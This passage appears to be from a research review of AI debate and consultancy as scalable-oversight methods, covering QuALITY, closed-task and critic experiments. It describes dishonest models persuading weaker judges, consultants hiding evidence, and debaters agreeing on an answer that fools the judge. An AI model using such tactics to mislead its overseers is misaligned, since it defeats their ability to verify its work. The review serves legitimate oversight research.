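Michael also objected that the critic in these experiments can agree with the proposer. To Michael, this sounded like "a scaffolded grader", a judge with extra machinery, and not like adversarial debate. A critic who is free to agree gives the judge a second opinion, and the judge can do well just by adopting it. Requiring the critic to attack every answer would also test whether the judge can tell real flaws from invented ones, but the critic would then have to attack right answers, which brings back the false advocacy that open consultancy was meant to remove.

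Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate was not adversarial and said they wanted to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial debate. In their version, when the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and otherwise neither gets anything. If the judge decides whether they are wrong, the debaters can avoid the penalty by agreeing on an answer that fools the judge.

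## Debates over evidence the judge cannot see

Much of the early evidence that debate beats a single expert comes from one reading test. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains multiple-choice questions about English texts that average about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The people who wrote and checked the questions had read each text in full. Readers in a hurry could answer only half of the questions, while careful readers got 93.5 per cent right. Most of the texts are science-fiction stories, so someone who hasn't read a story can seldom work out the answer from general knowledge.

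This is convenient for research on oversight because experimenters can create experts by giving them the story and a non-expert judge by withholding it or limiting the reading time, then score the verdicts against answers they already know.

### Two null results

In the first of these experiments, judges could see the story, but only briefly. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short passages copied from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

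The judges were 194 crowdworkers with 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some also saw the copied passages for both answers, and others saw the story, the passages and the arguments. On roughly half the questions, those with the most carefully chosen wrong answers, judges were right 68.0 per cent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with the passages and 71.7 per cent with the passages and arguments. The order was the same on the remaining questions. In a survey afterwards, judges who said they had read the passages were more accurate than those who hadn't, but there was no such difference for the arguments. Nearly a quarter said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

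Parrish and colleagues suspected that one turn wasn't enough, because their writers had argued independently and nobody had pointed out the flaws in anybody else's case. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they hired ten professional writers to reply to the existing arguments. They also kept only the more accurate half of a group of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes for each judgement.

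One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer was that it wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was that it was delivering them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that this concern is typical of bounty hunters. The writer defending the right answer pointed out that no bounty hunters appear in the story and quoted the ship as saying, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

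Replies like this one didn't help overall. Judges who saw the story and the copied passages, but no arguments, were right 74.8 per cent of the time. Those who also saw arguments were right 72.8 per cent of the time after the opening arguments and 72.2 per cent after the replies. The differences were not statistically significant, even when the judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result, because raters gave the arguments and replies more than 7 out of 10 on average and found that 85 to 90 per cent of the replies addressed the argument they were meant to answer.

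The choice of baseline matters more. In the two-turn experiment, every judge had the story and the passages that both sides considered most useful. The experiment therefore tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the evidence, and it found no benefit.

### Hiding the story

In 2023 Michael and colleagues gave the judge no direct access to the stories being debated, which averaged 27,700 characters. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. A consultant had twice that allowance, to match the two debaters combined. The software highlighted exact quotes so that the judge could be sure they were genuine, but the judge had to take the rest of the transcript on trust.

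The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging. They debated questions that most hurried readers had got wrong and all careful readers had got right. Judges first saw only the question and had almost no idea of the answer. In 91 per cent of debates, they initially gave each option a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

When humans played the experts, judges reached the right verdict in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 played the experts, judges were right in 78 per cent of 87 debates and 80 per cent of 76 consultancies, and the difference was not significant.

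The evidence for the human result isn't especially strong. The p-value treats sessions as independent, though some shared a story or even a question. Michael and colleagues also didn't introduce consultancy until June, four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of debaters changed during that time. They ran partial controls to check whether these problems explained the result.

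Human consultants assigned the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. If half the human consultants were assigned the wrong answer, the overall accuracy of 74 per cent means that judges were right about 88 per cent of the time with the honest ones. With GPT-4, judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent). GPT-4 was a poor liar, and a judge who caught it lying could tell which answer was right. When it told the truth, the judge found no lie but could never be sure that there wasn't one. The respectable accuracy with AI consultants therefore depended on GPT-4 lying poorly, a weakness that better models might not have.

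GPT-4 was also a poor debater. About 35 per cent of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3 per cent for human debaters.

In 52 per cent of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants supplied more new quotation per round than the two debaters together (402 characters against 362), and their judges had seen more of the story by the end (5.8 per cent against 3.5 per cent). These judges still made more mistakes, because one side had chosen every passage they saw.

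The judges' own probabilities show the same pattern. Their score for each session was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for every time they asked for another round. A judge who said 50 per cent at the start and stopped there would score −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Under this rule, which penalises confident mistakes and long sessions, the average judge in a consultancy would have scored better by not consulting the expert at all.

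### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues kept the story hidden from the judge but used AI experts, chiefly GPT-4-Turbo. A program compared each quote with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled it verified or unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotes, but the program couldn't detect when a genuine quote was taken out of context.

The table gives the percentage of right verdicts.

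| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 | 89 or more |
| AI model | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

The last figure for people comes from the readers who checked QuALITY's hard questions. Debate's 28-point gain over no help is approximate because the unaided figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions, while the consultancies and debates covered 47. Debate's 10-point lead over consultancy is more reliable, as it was significant whether or not human judges could question the experts.

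Michael and colleagues, who also used human judges, had measured judge accuracy of 78 per cent with AI debate and 80 per cent with AI consultancy. The judges and questions were different, but the comparison suggests that debate's new lead came mostly from better debates, since accuracy with consultancy had hardly changed. Fleming later repeated the experiment on a small scale in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* and found that debate could still help without any effort to make the models more persuasive.

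Khan and colleagues used a method called best-of-N to make their debaters more persuasive. The model writes N versions of its next speech. A second model, which can't see the story, reads each version alongside a stock reply from the opponent and estimates how likely it would be to choose this debater's answer. The version with the highest score goes into the transcript. The procedure never uses the true answer, so it resembles a small amount of training to please the judge.

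To measure persuasiveness, they held a tournament among 20 debaters, each of whom argued both sides, and gave them Elo ratings like those of chess players. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win a share of their debates equal to

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection was rated 141 points above Claude 2.1 without selection, which corresponds to winning about 69 per cent of the time.

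More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. When each model debated a copy of itself, the AI judge was right more often if the model was highly rated. Persuasiveness helped both sides, but it helped the side with the right answer more. Human judges were also more accurate when two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated each other than when two copies of a lower-rated model, either Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5, did.

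In consultancy, the same selection made verdicts less accurate. As N increased, consultants won more often, and those defending wrong answers improved most. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already taught the models to argue well for right answers, so they had more room to improve on wrong ones. The AI judge also believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time, according to Michael (2024) in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. If that rate applies to the consultancies in the table, the judge's 54 per cent accuracy means it accepted about 94 per cent of right answers and 86 per cent of wrong ones. Part of debate's 22-point lead therefore reflects how badly this particular judge handled consultancy.

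The benefit of persuasiveness was smaller in later experiments. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that choosing the best of four speeches made a debater more persuasive but didn't clearly improve the verdicts. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the debater model itself chose the most persuasive speech. Stronger debaters did lead to more accurate verdicts when the judge couldn't see the source text, but the effect was weaker than Khan and colleagues had reported.

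### What the opponent's quotes do

Suppose the judge of the question about the alien ship can't read the story and hears only from a consultant, who says the passengers are going to bounty hunters. The consultant quotes the line about the masters' displeasure, and the software verifies the quote. The judge asks what the masters want, according to the story. The consultant can repeat that the masters want the passengers undamaged and never mention the line about questioning and examining them. The judge can't ask for that line because he doesn't know it exists.

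An opponent with the same text can quote a passage that contradicts a false claim. That takes one speech, and it works even if the judge hasn't thought of the right question. When nobody quotes contrary evidence in consultancy, the judge can't tell whether the consultant is right or is hiding the evidence, whereas in debate the opponent would have quoted any that existed.

Suppose, for illustration, that the two answers start out equally likely, that a decisive contrary quote exists whenever the proposed answer is wrong, and that an opponent finds it 80 per cent of the time. If no such quote appears in the debate, the probability that the proposed answer is right rises from 50 per cent to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2), or about 83 per cent. If a consultant would never reveal the quote, its absence leaves the probability at 50 per cent.

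Michael and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why debaters quoted less than consultants yet left the judge better informed. The judge can give some weight to a claim that a well-informed opponent hasn't refuted, even without a supporting quote. For example, no quote could prove the claim that no bounty hunters appear in the story, but an opponent could disprove it with a single line.

The mistakes Khan and colleagues found fit this account. They read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong verdicts in their main human experiment. In 74 per cent of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67 per cent of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes, often missing a line that would have settled the question. In 26 per cent of the mistaken debates, the error was partly due to an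 answer that was hard to support with any quote.

This may also explain why best-of-N had opposite effects in the two formats. Stronger debaters used more verified quotes and preferred longer ones, so selecting for persuasiveness partly meant selecting better evidence. When the story favours the right answer, the debater defending it has more good quotes to choose from. A consultant defending the wrong answer can use the same search to find the few quotes that make it look plausible, with no opponent to quote the rest of the story.

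### How much of the gain is retrieval

Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can see the passage. They think this suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from verifying answers better. The experiments support this view, and probably a stronger version of it.

Khan and colleagues' AI judge was right 48 per cent of the time with no help, 75.6 per cent after a debate and 92.5 per cent when it read the story. Debate therefore provided about 62 per cent of the benefit of reading the story (27.6 of 44.5 points). Kenton and colleagues found the same order on a group of three tasks with hidden source texts, one of them QuALITY. All four of their judge models did best when they read the source. Even the weakest did better with the whole article than with excerpts chosen by a stronger model, and it did no better with debate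 than with no help. Judges who have the text can reach these scores without debate, so the improvement from debate could come entirely from seeing parts of the text.

Khan and colleagues tested this more directly by running debates and consultancies with quotes only, with arguments only, and with both. The AI judge was much more accurate with quotes alone than with both. It was least accurate with arguments alone, because experts defending wrong answers could lie more easily. Parrish and colleagues had seen a weaker version of this pattern in people, whose accuracy rose about five points with copied passages and fell one or two when the arguments were added. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study seem to have understood that the quotes were more useful, since 81 per cent of the 16 who answered a questionnaire said they relied mostly on them.

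If quotes alone work better than quotes with arguments, the result of a debate depends at least as much on skill at finding quotes as on reasoning skill. That would undercut a common reason for hiding the text. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses the same kind of QuALITY debate, argues that a judge without the story must decide solely on the quality of the arguments, so the result depends more on reasoning skill.

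The cleanest test would compare a judge who has only the story with one who has the story and a debate about it. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues included the second condition in their main comparisons. The two experiments from 2022 come closest, and in both, the arguments didn't help the judges. But those arguments were short, and the freelancers who wrote them replied to one another at most once. A strong AI debater might still help a judge who has the story, for instance by explaining how two distant scenes are connected. Five minutes with the passages may also have been enough for human judges to score as high as they were likely to on these questions, leaving debate little room to help.

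Retrieval can be valuable even when the judge has access to the whole text. Judges in the first 2022 experiment had the full story, but the copied passages still helped because 90 seconds was too short to read it. Many real supervisors will also have access to far more material than they have time to read. Michael and colleagues were encouraged that judges usually reached the right verdict after seeing only 3.5 per cent of the story, since the same approach might work for questions that draw on much larger bodies of text.

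### Lacking access and lacking ability

The debaters' only advantage over a judge who can't see the story is that they know where the relevant line is. That advantage ends once one of them quotes the line about questioning and examining the passengers, because the judge understands it as well as they do and the software guarantees that the quote is genuine.

Other judges can see all the evidence but lack the ability to evaluate it. Someone checking a mathematical proof may have every line and still be unable to tell whether a given line follows from the one before. A critic can point to that line, but the judge still needs the skill to assess the objection, and the proposer can offer a fluent defence. No program can settle the dispute by matching strings. The theory requires judges to be reliable on small claims, and QuALITY meets this requirement by making the decisive claims very easy to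 check.

Khan and colleagues limited their conclusions to cases where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without a quote checker, they wrote, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it was right. They expected other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics, and noted that some of a model's knowledge may be hard to cite. Kenton and colleagues called the judge's disadvantage in such experiments artificial and argued that the gap between judge and debaters should come from differences in various abilities, not only in information.

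Even so, the 2023 and 2024 results set expectations for the field. They were the first clear successes after two null results, and verdicts improved as debaters became more persuasive. Researchers later trained debaters on the same stories, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarised the record more cautiously, saying that debate beats consultancy when the debaters have a text the judge can't see, but doesn't consistently beat a judge answering alone when they have no such text. In their own experiments, they gave the debaters no privileged text and instead used debaters more capable than the judges.

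Khan and colleagues first tried debates in which nothing was hidden from the judge, and turned to QuALITY when those didn't help. One of them, Valentine, later wrote that a few weeks of attempts without any training were not strong evidence against debate. Valentine thought hiding information was a good setup for the time being, but wanted to see GPT-4 judge debates between GPT-5 models with all the information visible, on tasks where GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4. Valentine said that if debate didn't help GPT-4 there, that would count against debate.

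## Debates over problems the judge can see in full

When the judge can read everything the debaters can, debate can improve the verdict only if the debaters explain something the judge wouldn't have worked out alone. Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of this in 2024, using nine sets of 128 two-option questions and about five million model calls.

Three of the nine sets came with a source text that the judge couldn't see. In five others, called closed tasks, the judge and debaters had the same information. MMLU covers school and college subjects, GPQA contains very hard science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. In the other two closed sets, the options were complete solutions. For grade-school maths, the judge chose between two short programs, only one of which produced the right number. For PrOntoQA, a set of simple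 logic puzzles, the wrong option was the correct chain of reasoning with "is" changed to "is not", or the reverse. The ninth set, MMMU, consists of college-level questions about images that both the judge and debaters could see.

Gemini Pro 1.5 was the expert in every case. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Each debate had three rounds. Both sides wrote at the same time, with a limit of 150 words per speech.

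Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, though the difference on the image questions is significant according to the study's main text but not according to an appendix. Since assigned consultancy is a weak baseline, comparing debate with a judge answering alone is more informative. A correct verdict after a debate may only reflect what the judge already knew, so Carro and colleagues account for the judge's prior beliefs in their own experiments.

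| Task type | Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Gemma 7B | No better |
| Hidden text | The other three text judges | Better |
| Closed | Gemma 7B | Worse |
| Closed | GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Closed | Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Closed | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |
| Images | Gemini Pro 1.5 | No significant difference (*p* = 0.11) |

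Without hidden text, debate helped one judge out of four. This is weak evidence, because if debate had no effect, five independent tests would still produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 about 23 per cent of the time.

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and when Gemini Pro 1.5 judged copies of itself, the judge was as capable as the debaters. They concluded that debate offered a small benefit or none on closed tasks. The image questions are even weaker evidence about oversight, because Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only model that could read images and so had to judge itself. When asked directly, it answered only 71 per cent of these questions correctly, so the debaters often didn't know the answer either.

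Better debaters made little difference on the closed tasks. Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters, from Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 selection, in one-round debates. The debaters differed less in persuasiveness on closed tasks than on tasks with hidden text, and the judge's accuracy varied less too. All five were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. But the main judge in this test, Gemini Pro 1.5, could answer most of the questions by itself, so some of this advantage probably came from the judge's own knowledge.

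*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a similar pattern on TruthfulQA, using debates modelled on Kenton and colleagues'. The judge's performance rose with its general ability, while the debaters' performance stayed flat as they became more capable. The paper interprets this to mean that a good judge stays effective against very persuasive debaters. But the same pattern would also appear if the judge ignored the speeches and relied on its own knowledge, so the result doesn't show that the debate helped.

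### When the judge misses the point

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 closed-task debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, their strongest judge, chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error, and in the twelfth the honest debater argued badly. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use it.

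Suppose the premises are that Fae is a cat, that every cat is a carnivore and that no carnivore is herbivorous. One answer concludes that Fae is not herbivorous. The other inserts the step "cats are not carnivores" and concludes that Fae is herbivorous. The honest debater quotes the second premise and points out the contradiction. The judge has had that premise from the start, so the objection helps only if the judge can see that the two sentences conflict.

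The theory of debate assumes that the judge can settle the last small claim in dispute, but in these puzzles the judge often couldn't. A lack of general ability wasn't obviously the problem, since the same model had found the flaw as a debater. However, the sample contains only failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often the judge understood a good objection.

The 12 mistakes on TruthfulQA had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued poorly, and in two others the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. The judge made a logical error in one, and the last dispute couldn't be settled without outside information. Better judging would have helped with only some of these.

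Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges were unused to judging debates. Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly, so the judge working alone was doing a much more familiar task. They suggested fine-tuning judges, meaning training them further on judging debates. In their experiments, giving the judge six worked examples produced no significant improvement, and asking it to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or reduced its accuracy. They think a weak judge's own reasoning may have replaced better reasoning in the speeches.

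Another limitation is that developers had trained all the models to be honest, among other things. This may have handicapped the debater defending the wrong answer and made debate look better than it would with more skilful liars.

The debaters could argue as they liked within the word limit. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this kind of debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. A stricter protocol could make the honest debater name one false step and have the judge rule on that step alone. The judge would not have to weigh six speeches at once, but a judge who can't recognise a contradiction between two sentences would still get the puzzle wrong.

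### Letting both sides be wrong

Kenton and colleagues' judges always chose between two answers and could rely on exactly one being right. A supervisor checking a new program can't rely on that. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published experiments in which models wrote and defended their own answers. When two models proposed answers, both could be right or both wrong, and the judge could say so.

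The experiments used two pairs of models, with GPT-5-nano judging the stronger GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B judging the stronger Qwen3-8B. The tasks were BigCodeBench+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver works out from a few examples the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another, then applies it to a new grid.

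In one form of debate, two proposers each wrote a solution and argued about both. In the other, a single proposer defended a solution against a critic. Each form had a matching answer-only condition and a matching consultancy without any interaction, which for the two-proposer form was a double consultancy. In a seventh condition, the judge solved the problem alone. Debates had two rounds of speeches, and neither debater saw the other's speech from the same round while writing.

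The 16 comparisons between debate and consultancy covered every combination of two tasks, two pairs of models, two forms of debate and two ways of choosing speeches. Debate did worse in 11, tied in 4 and did better in 1. Debates between two proposers did significantly worse in 6 of their 8 comparisons and tied in the other 2. Debates between a proposer and a critic did worse in 5, tied in 2 and did better in 1.

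Consultancy was a stronger baseline here than in Kenton and colleagues' main comparison, because nobody had to defend an answer they hadn't chosen. This can't fully explain why debate failed to beat consultancy, since debate also failed to beat showing the judge only the solutions. In nearly every condition, the judge was at least as accurate without speeches as with them. On the programming problems, showing only the solutions significantly outperformed both forms of debate (*p* < 0.001). On ARC-AGI, it matched the best form of debate or consultancy.

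### Two wrong programs

The worst failure came when two copies of GPT-5-mini both submitted programs that didn't work. The judge should have rejected both, but it did so only 11 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 62 per cent after a double consultancy.

Elasky and Nakasako also measured the false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted. These are the rates for the GPT-5 models on programming problems with two proposers.

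| What the judge saw | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|
| The two programs only | 30% |
| The programs and a double consultancy | 39% |
| The programs and a debate | 90% |

The earlier task of finding the largest sum of neighbouring numbers shows how an exchange of criticism could have this effect. One proposer's program might return 0 when every number in the list is negative, while the other's crashes if the list has only one number. Each proposer points out the other's bug, and together these criticisms are a good reason to reject both programs. But each proposer also has a fluent reply, perhaps that such lists are too unusual to matter. A judge that finds the replies more convincing than the criticisms ends up with more reasons to accept the programs than it had before the debate.

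Elasky and Nakasako's explanation is that the judge sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. In a double consultancy, which lacks that exchange, the judge keeps more of its initial doubt.

Their preliminary data point to a slightly different habit, though, that of ruling both sides correct. The 90 per cent figure also fits this better, if it counts each wrong program separately, because a judge who assumed that exactly one side was right would accept only one of the two wrong programs, or 50 per cent. The judge may therefore have been accepting any program that came with a good defence, rather than looking for a winner. If so, reminding it that both programs could be wrong might not be enough.

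Debate changed 21 per cent of the judge's verdicts relative to the answer-only condition, while double consultancy changed 4.6 per cent. Of the changes after debate, 76 per cent made the verdict less accurate. Even if all the others were improvements, the debate speeches reduced accuracy by about 11 percentage points overall.

Overall accuracy can make this problem look smaller than it is. Both GPT-5-mini proposers were right in 82 per cent of the programming rounds, so both were wrong in at most 18 per cent. A gap of about 51 points in those rounds lowers total accuracy by at most 9 points, even though those are the rounds where oversight is needed.

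The effect on training could be larger. Youden's J measures the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers. With a false positive rate of 90 per cent, J can't exceed 0.10 for these debates even if the judge accepts every working program, so training on the verdicts would reward broken programs almost as often as working ones. The limit is 0.61 for double consultancy and 0.70 when the judge sees only the programs.

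A critic with no program of its own to defend removes one source of this confusion, because the judge can believe the critic without accepting another program. In most of the February experiments, using such a critic wasn't enough to make debate better than consultancy. Elasky and colleagues did find gains from proposer-critic debates in their later study, which they attribute in their summary to judges above a certain level of ability.

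### What the answer is worth without the argument

A judge in a debate receives a stronger model's answer as well as its arguments, and the answer can be valuable even if the arguments are useless. If *D* is the judge's score when it solves the problem alone, and *A* and *F* are again its scores with the answer only and after a full debate, then

*F* − *D* = (*A* − *D*) + (*F* − *A*)

The first bracket is the value of seeing the answer, and the second is the value of what the debaters said about it. Elasky and Nakasako found that the second was about zero or negative, so any improvement on the judge's unaided work came from seeing the answer.

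Seeing a proposed answer can help a judge because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In an ARC-AGI puzzle, for example, the rule might be to reflect each shape and change its colour. A judge might never find this rule by studying the examples, but if someone shows it a completed grid with reflected, recoloured shapes, it can check whether the examples follow the same rule.

Trusting the answer also works if the model is usually right. A judge who accepted both solutions in every round would give the correct verdict in 82 per cent of the GPT-5 programming rounds, but in only 6 per cent of the Qwen rounds on ARC-AGI, where both proposers rarely succeeded. The GPT-5 judge rejected 70 per cent of the wrong programs when it saw no speeches, so it wasn't just trusting the answers and must have had some ability to tell when a program didn't work.

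Separating the effect of seeing candidate answers from the effect of hearing arguments also helps reconcile the two studies. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge working alone already saw both options, including two whole programs in the maths set and two complete chains of reasoning in the logic set. This baseline was close to an answer-only condition, so debate could add only arguments. Elasky and Nakasako's judge had to produce its own solution when it worked alone, which made that baseline easier to beat. Once judges had the candidate answers, speeches brought little or no consistent benefit in either study.

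A judge who sees no speeches can make different mistakes from one who does. In their later study, Elasky and colleagues found that a judge with only the answer tried to verify it and sometimes worked out a wrong rule, which led it to reject a right answer. After hearing one side argue, the judge more often accepted a plausible answer that was wrong. A good speech could in principle prevent the first kind of mistake by showing the judge where its reasoning failed, but an equally fluent speech can also persuade the judge to abandon a justified rejection.

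### Faults in the questions

When two models examined each other's programs in the February debates, their disagreements often exposed a faulty test or an unclear instruction in the problem itself. Consultancies didn't reveal these faults, and verdict accuracy doesn't measure the benefit of finding them.

This led Elasky and Nakasako to check BigCodeBench, the set of 1,140 programming problems they had started with. They found 171 with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions. A broken test can mark a working program as wrong, and a judge who correctly accepts that program is then scored as wrong too. Cleaning up the set to make BigCodeBench+ raised the judge's measured accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. That is far more than the 5.1 points by which debate won its only comparison with consultancy, so errors in the questions can easily outweigh the effect researchers are trying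 to measure.

The clean-up also suggests a use for debate that doesn't depend on the judge picking the right side. A developer could run debates about a set of test problems and inspect the ones that cause persistent disagreement. Some would be hard, and others would have no clear answer.

### Choosing the best of four speeches

Debate won only one comparison, which used best-of-4 selection on the speeches but kept the solutions the same. Selection improved the judge's verdicts in debates between a single GPT-5-mini proposer and a critic on ARC-AGI, but made them slightly worse in the matching consultancy.

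| | One version of each speech | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 72.6% | 80.1% |
| Consultancy | 78.0% | 75.0% |

Debate went from 5.4 points behind to 5.1 points ahead, a relative gain of 10.5 points. The corresponding gain for the Qwen models was 8.8 points, and both gains were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). On the programming problems, however, selection with a single proposer favoured consultancy by 1.9 points for the GPT-5 models and 2.3 for the Qwen models. The four comparisons with two proposers showed no significant difference.

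In the GPT-5 debates on ARC-AGI, most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. After selection, the false positive rate fell by 14.7 points in debate and stayed about the same in consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that speeches vary more in quality in debate, so selecting among them helps more. They also think task difficulty matters. GPT-5-mini was right in fewer than half of the ARC-AGI rounds, so a critic had many real errors to find, whereas the programs it wrote usually worked.

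This result is more encouraging than the best-of-4 result from Kenton and colleagues, who saw no clear improvement in verdicts and called that a mildly negative sign for debate training. But the benefit appeared on only one of Elasky and Nakasako's two tasks, and even there debate did not outperform the answer-only condition. Selection also only roughly approximates training. It can find a better defence of a wrong grid, or a better attack on one, but it can't correct the grid itself.

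Elasky and Nakasako did find that debate between a proposer and a critic produced more accurate answers than consultancy on the hardest questions, where most participants failed. The difference was 18.4 points, and they measured it separately from the accuracy of the verdicts. They credit the critic with making the proposer confront possible flaws. It isn't obvious how this worked, since the models wrote their solutions before the speeches began. Consultancy had more accurate answers on easy and medium questions, and more accurate verdicts at every level of difficulty.

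## What the critic's first message adds

In the February experiments, judges who heard a critic rarely did better than judges who saw only the answer. Earlier research on written critiques was more encouraging, but it tested whether critiques help people find flaws rather than whether people then reach the right verdict.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a text. One summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique correctly identified the setting as a video game. People found about 50 per cent more flaws when they had a model's critiques. In summaries written to mislead, they also found the intended flaw 50 per cent more often. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder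 to fault. But the models' ability to explain flaws showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to detect them, so a critic might detect that an answer is wrong without giving the judge anything to check.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used human ratings to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques tended to contain more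 real bugs and more nonexistent ones. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's draft caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

We can infer little from these results about how critiques affect the judging of correct answers. Saunders and colleagues made their model write a critique even when a summary was perfect, and McAleese and colleagues tested theirs on programs with known bugs. A judge who believes a critic's report of a nonexistent bug may reject a correct answer.

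### A critic who may agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues measured how a critique affects the judge's verdict. The proposer solves the problem. The critic then works through the solution and, in its first message, records whether it agrees and usually why. In a full debate, two rounds of speeches follow, and neither side can change its position. The judge then gives one verdict on the solution and another on the critic's stance.

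The instructions describe the exchange as a collaborative review. They tell the critic to agree with any reasonable solution, and warn that it will lose if it disagrees with one that the judge finds correct. On programming tasks, the critic may only argue about whether the program gives the right output, not about its speed or style.

The original study used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, which come with automatic tests, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI grid puzzles. It tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge from the same developer. In some pairs, the debater was much more capable than the judge. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 per cent. In June, Elasky and colleagues added three pairs, tested on competition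 mathematics.

This table gives the judge's macro-F1 with the answer only and with the critic's first message.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Single critique | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | +18.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | +2.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | −1.6 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | +17.7 |
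| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | +14.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | +6.8 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | −2.3 |

The three large gains on code and logic are statistically significant, and the two small changes on code are not.

The leads over open consultancy given earlier come from full debates, the comparison Elasky and colleagues emphasise. For the two code pairs that showed no lead, the data rule out a benefit of more than about 3 to 5 points. For the other three original pairs, Elasky and colleagues give a range of 7 to 16 points. The low end is 7 because one lead shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 under a simpler prompt. With mathematics included, they count gains on five of eight pairs.

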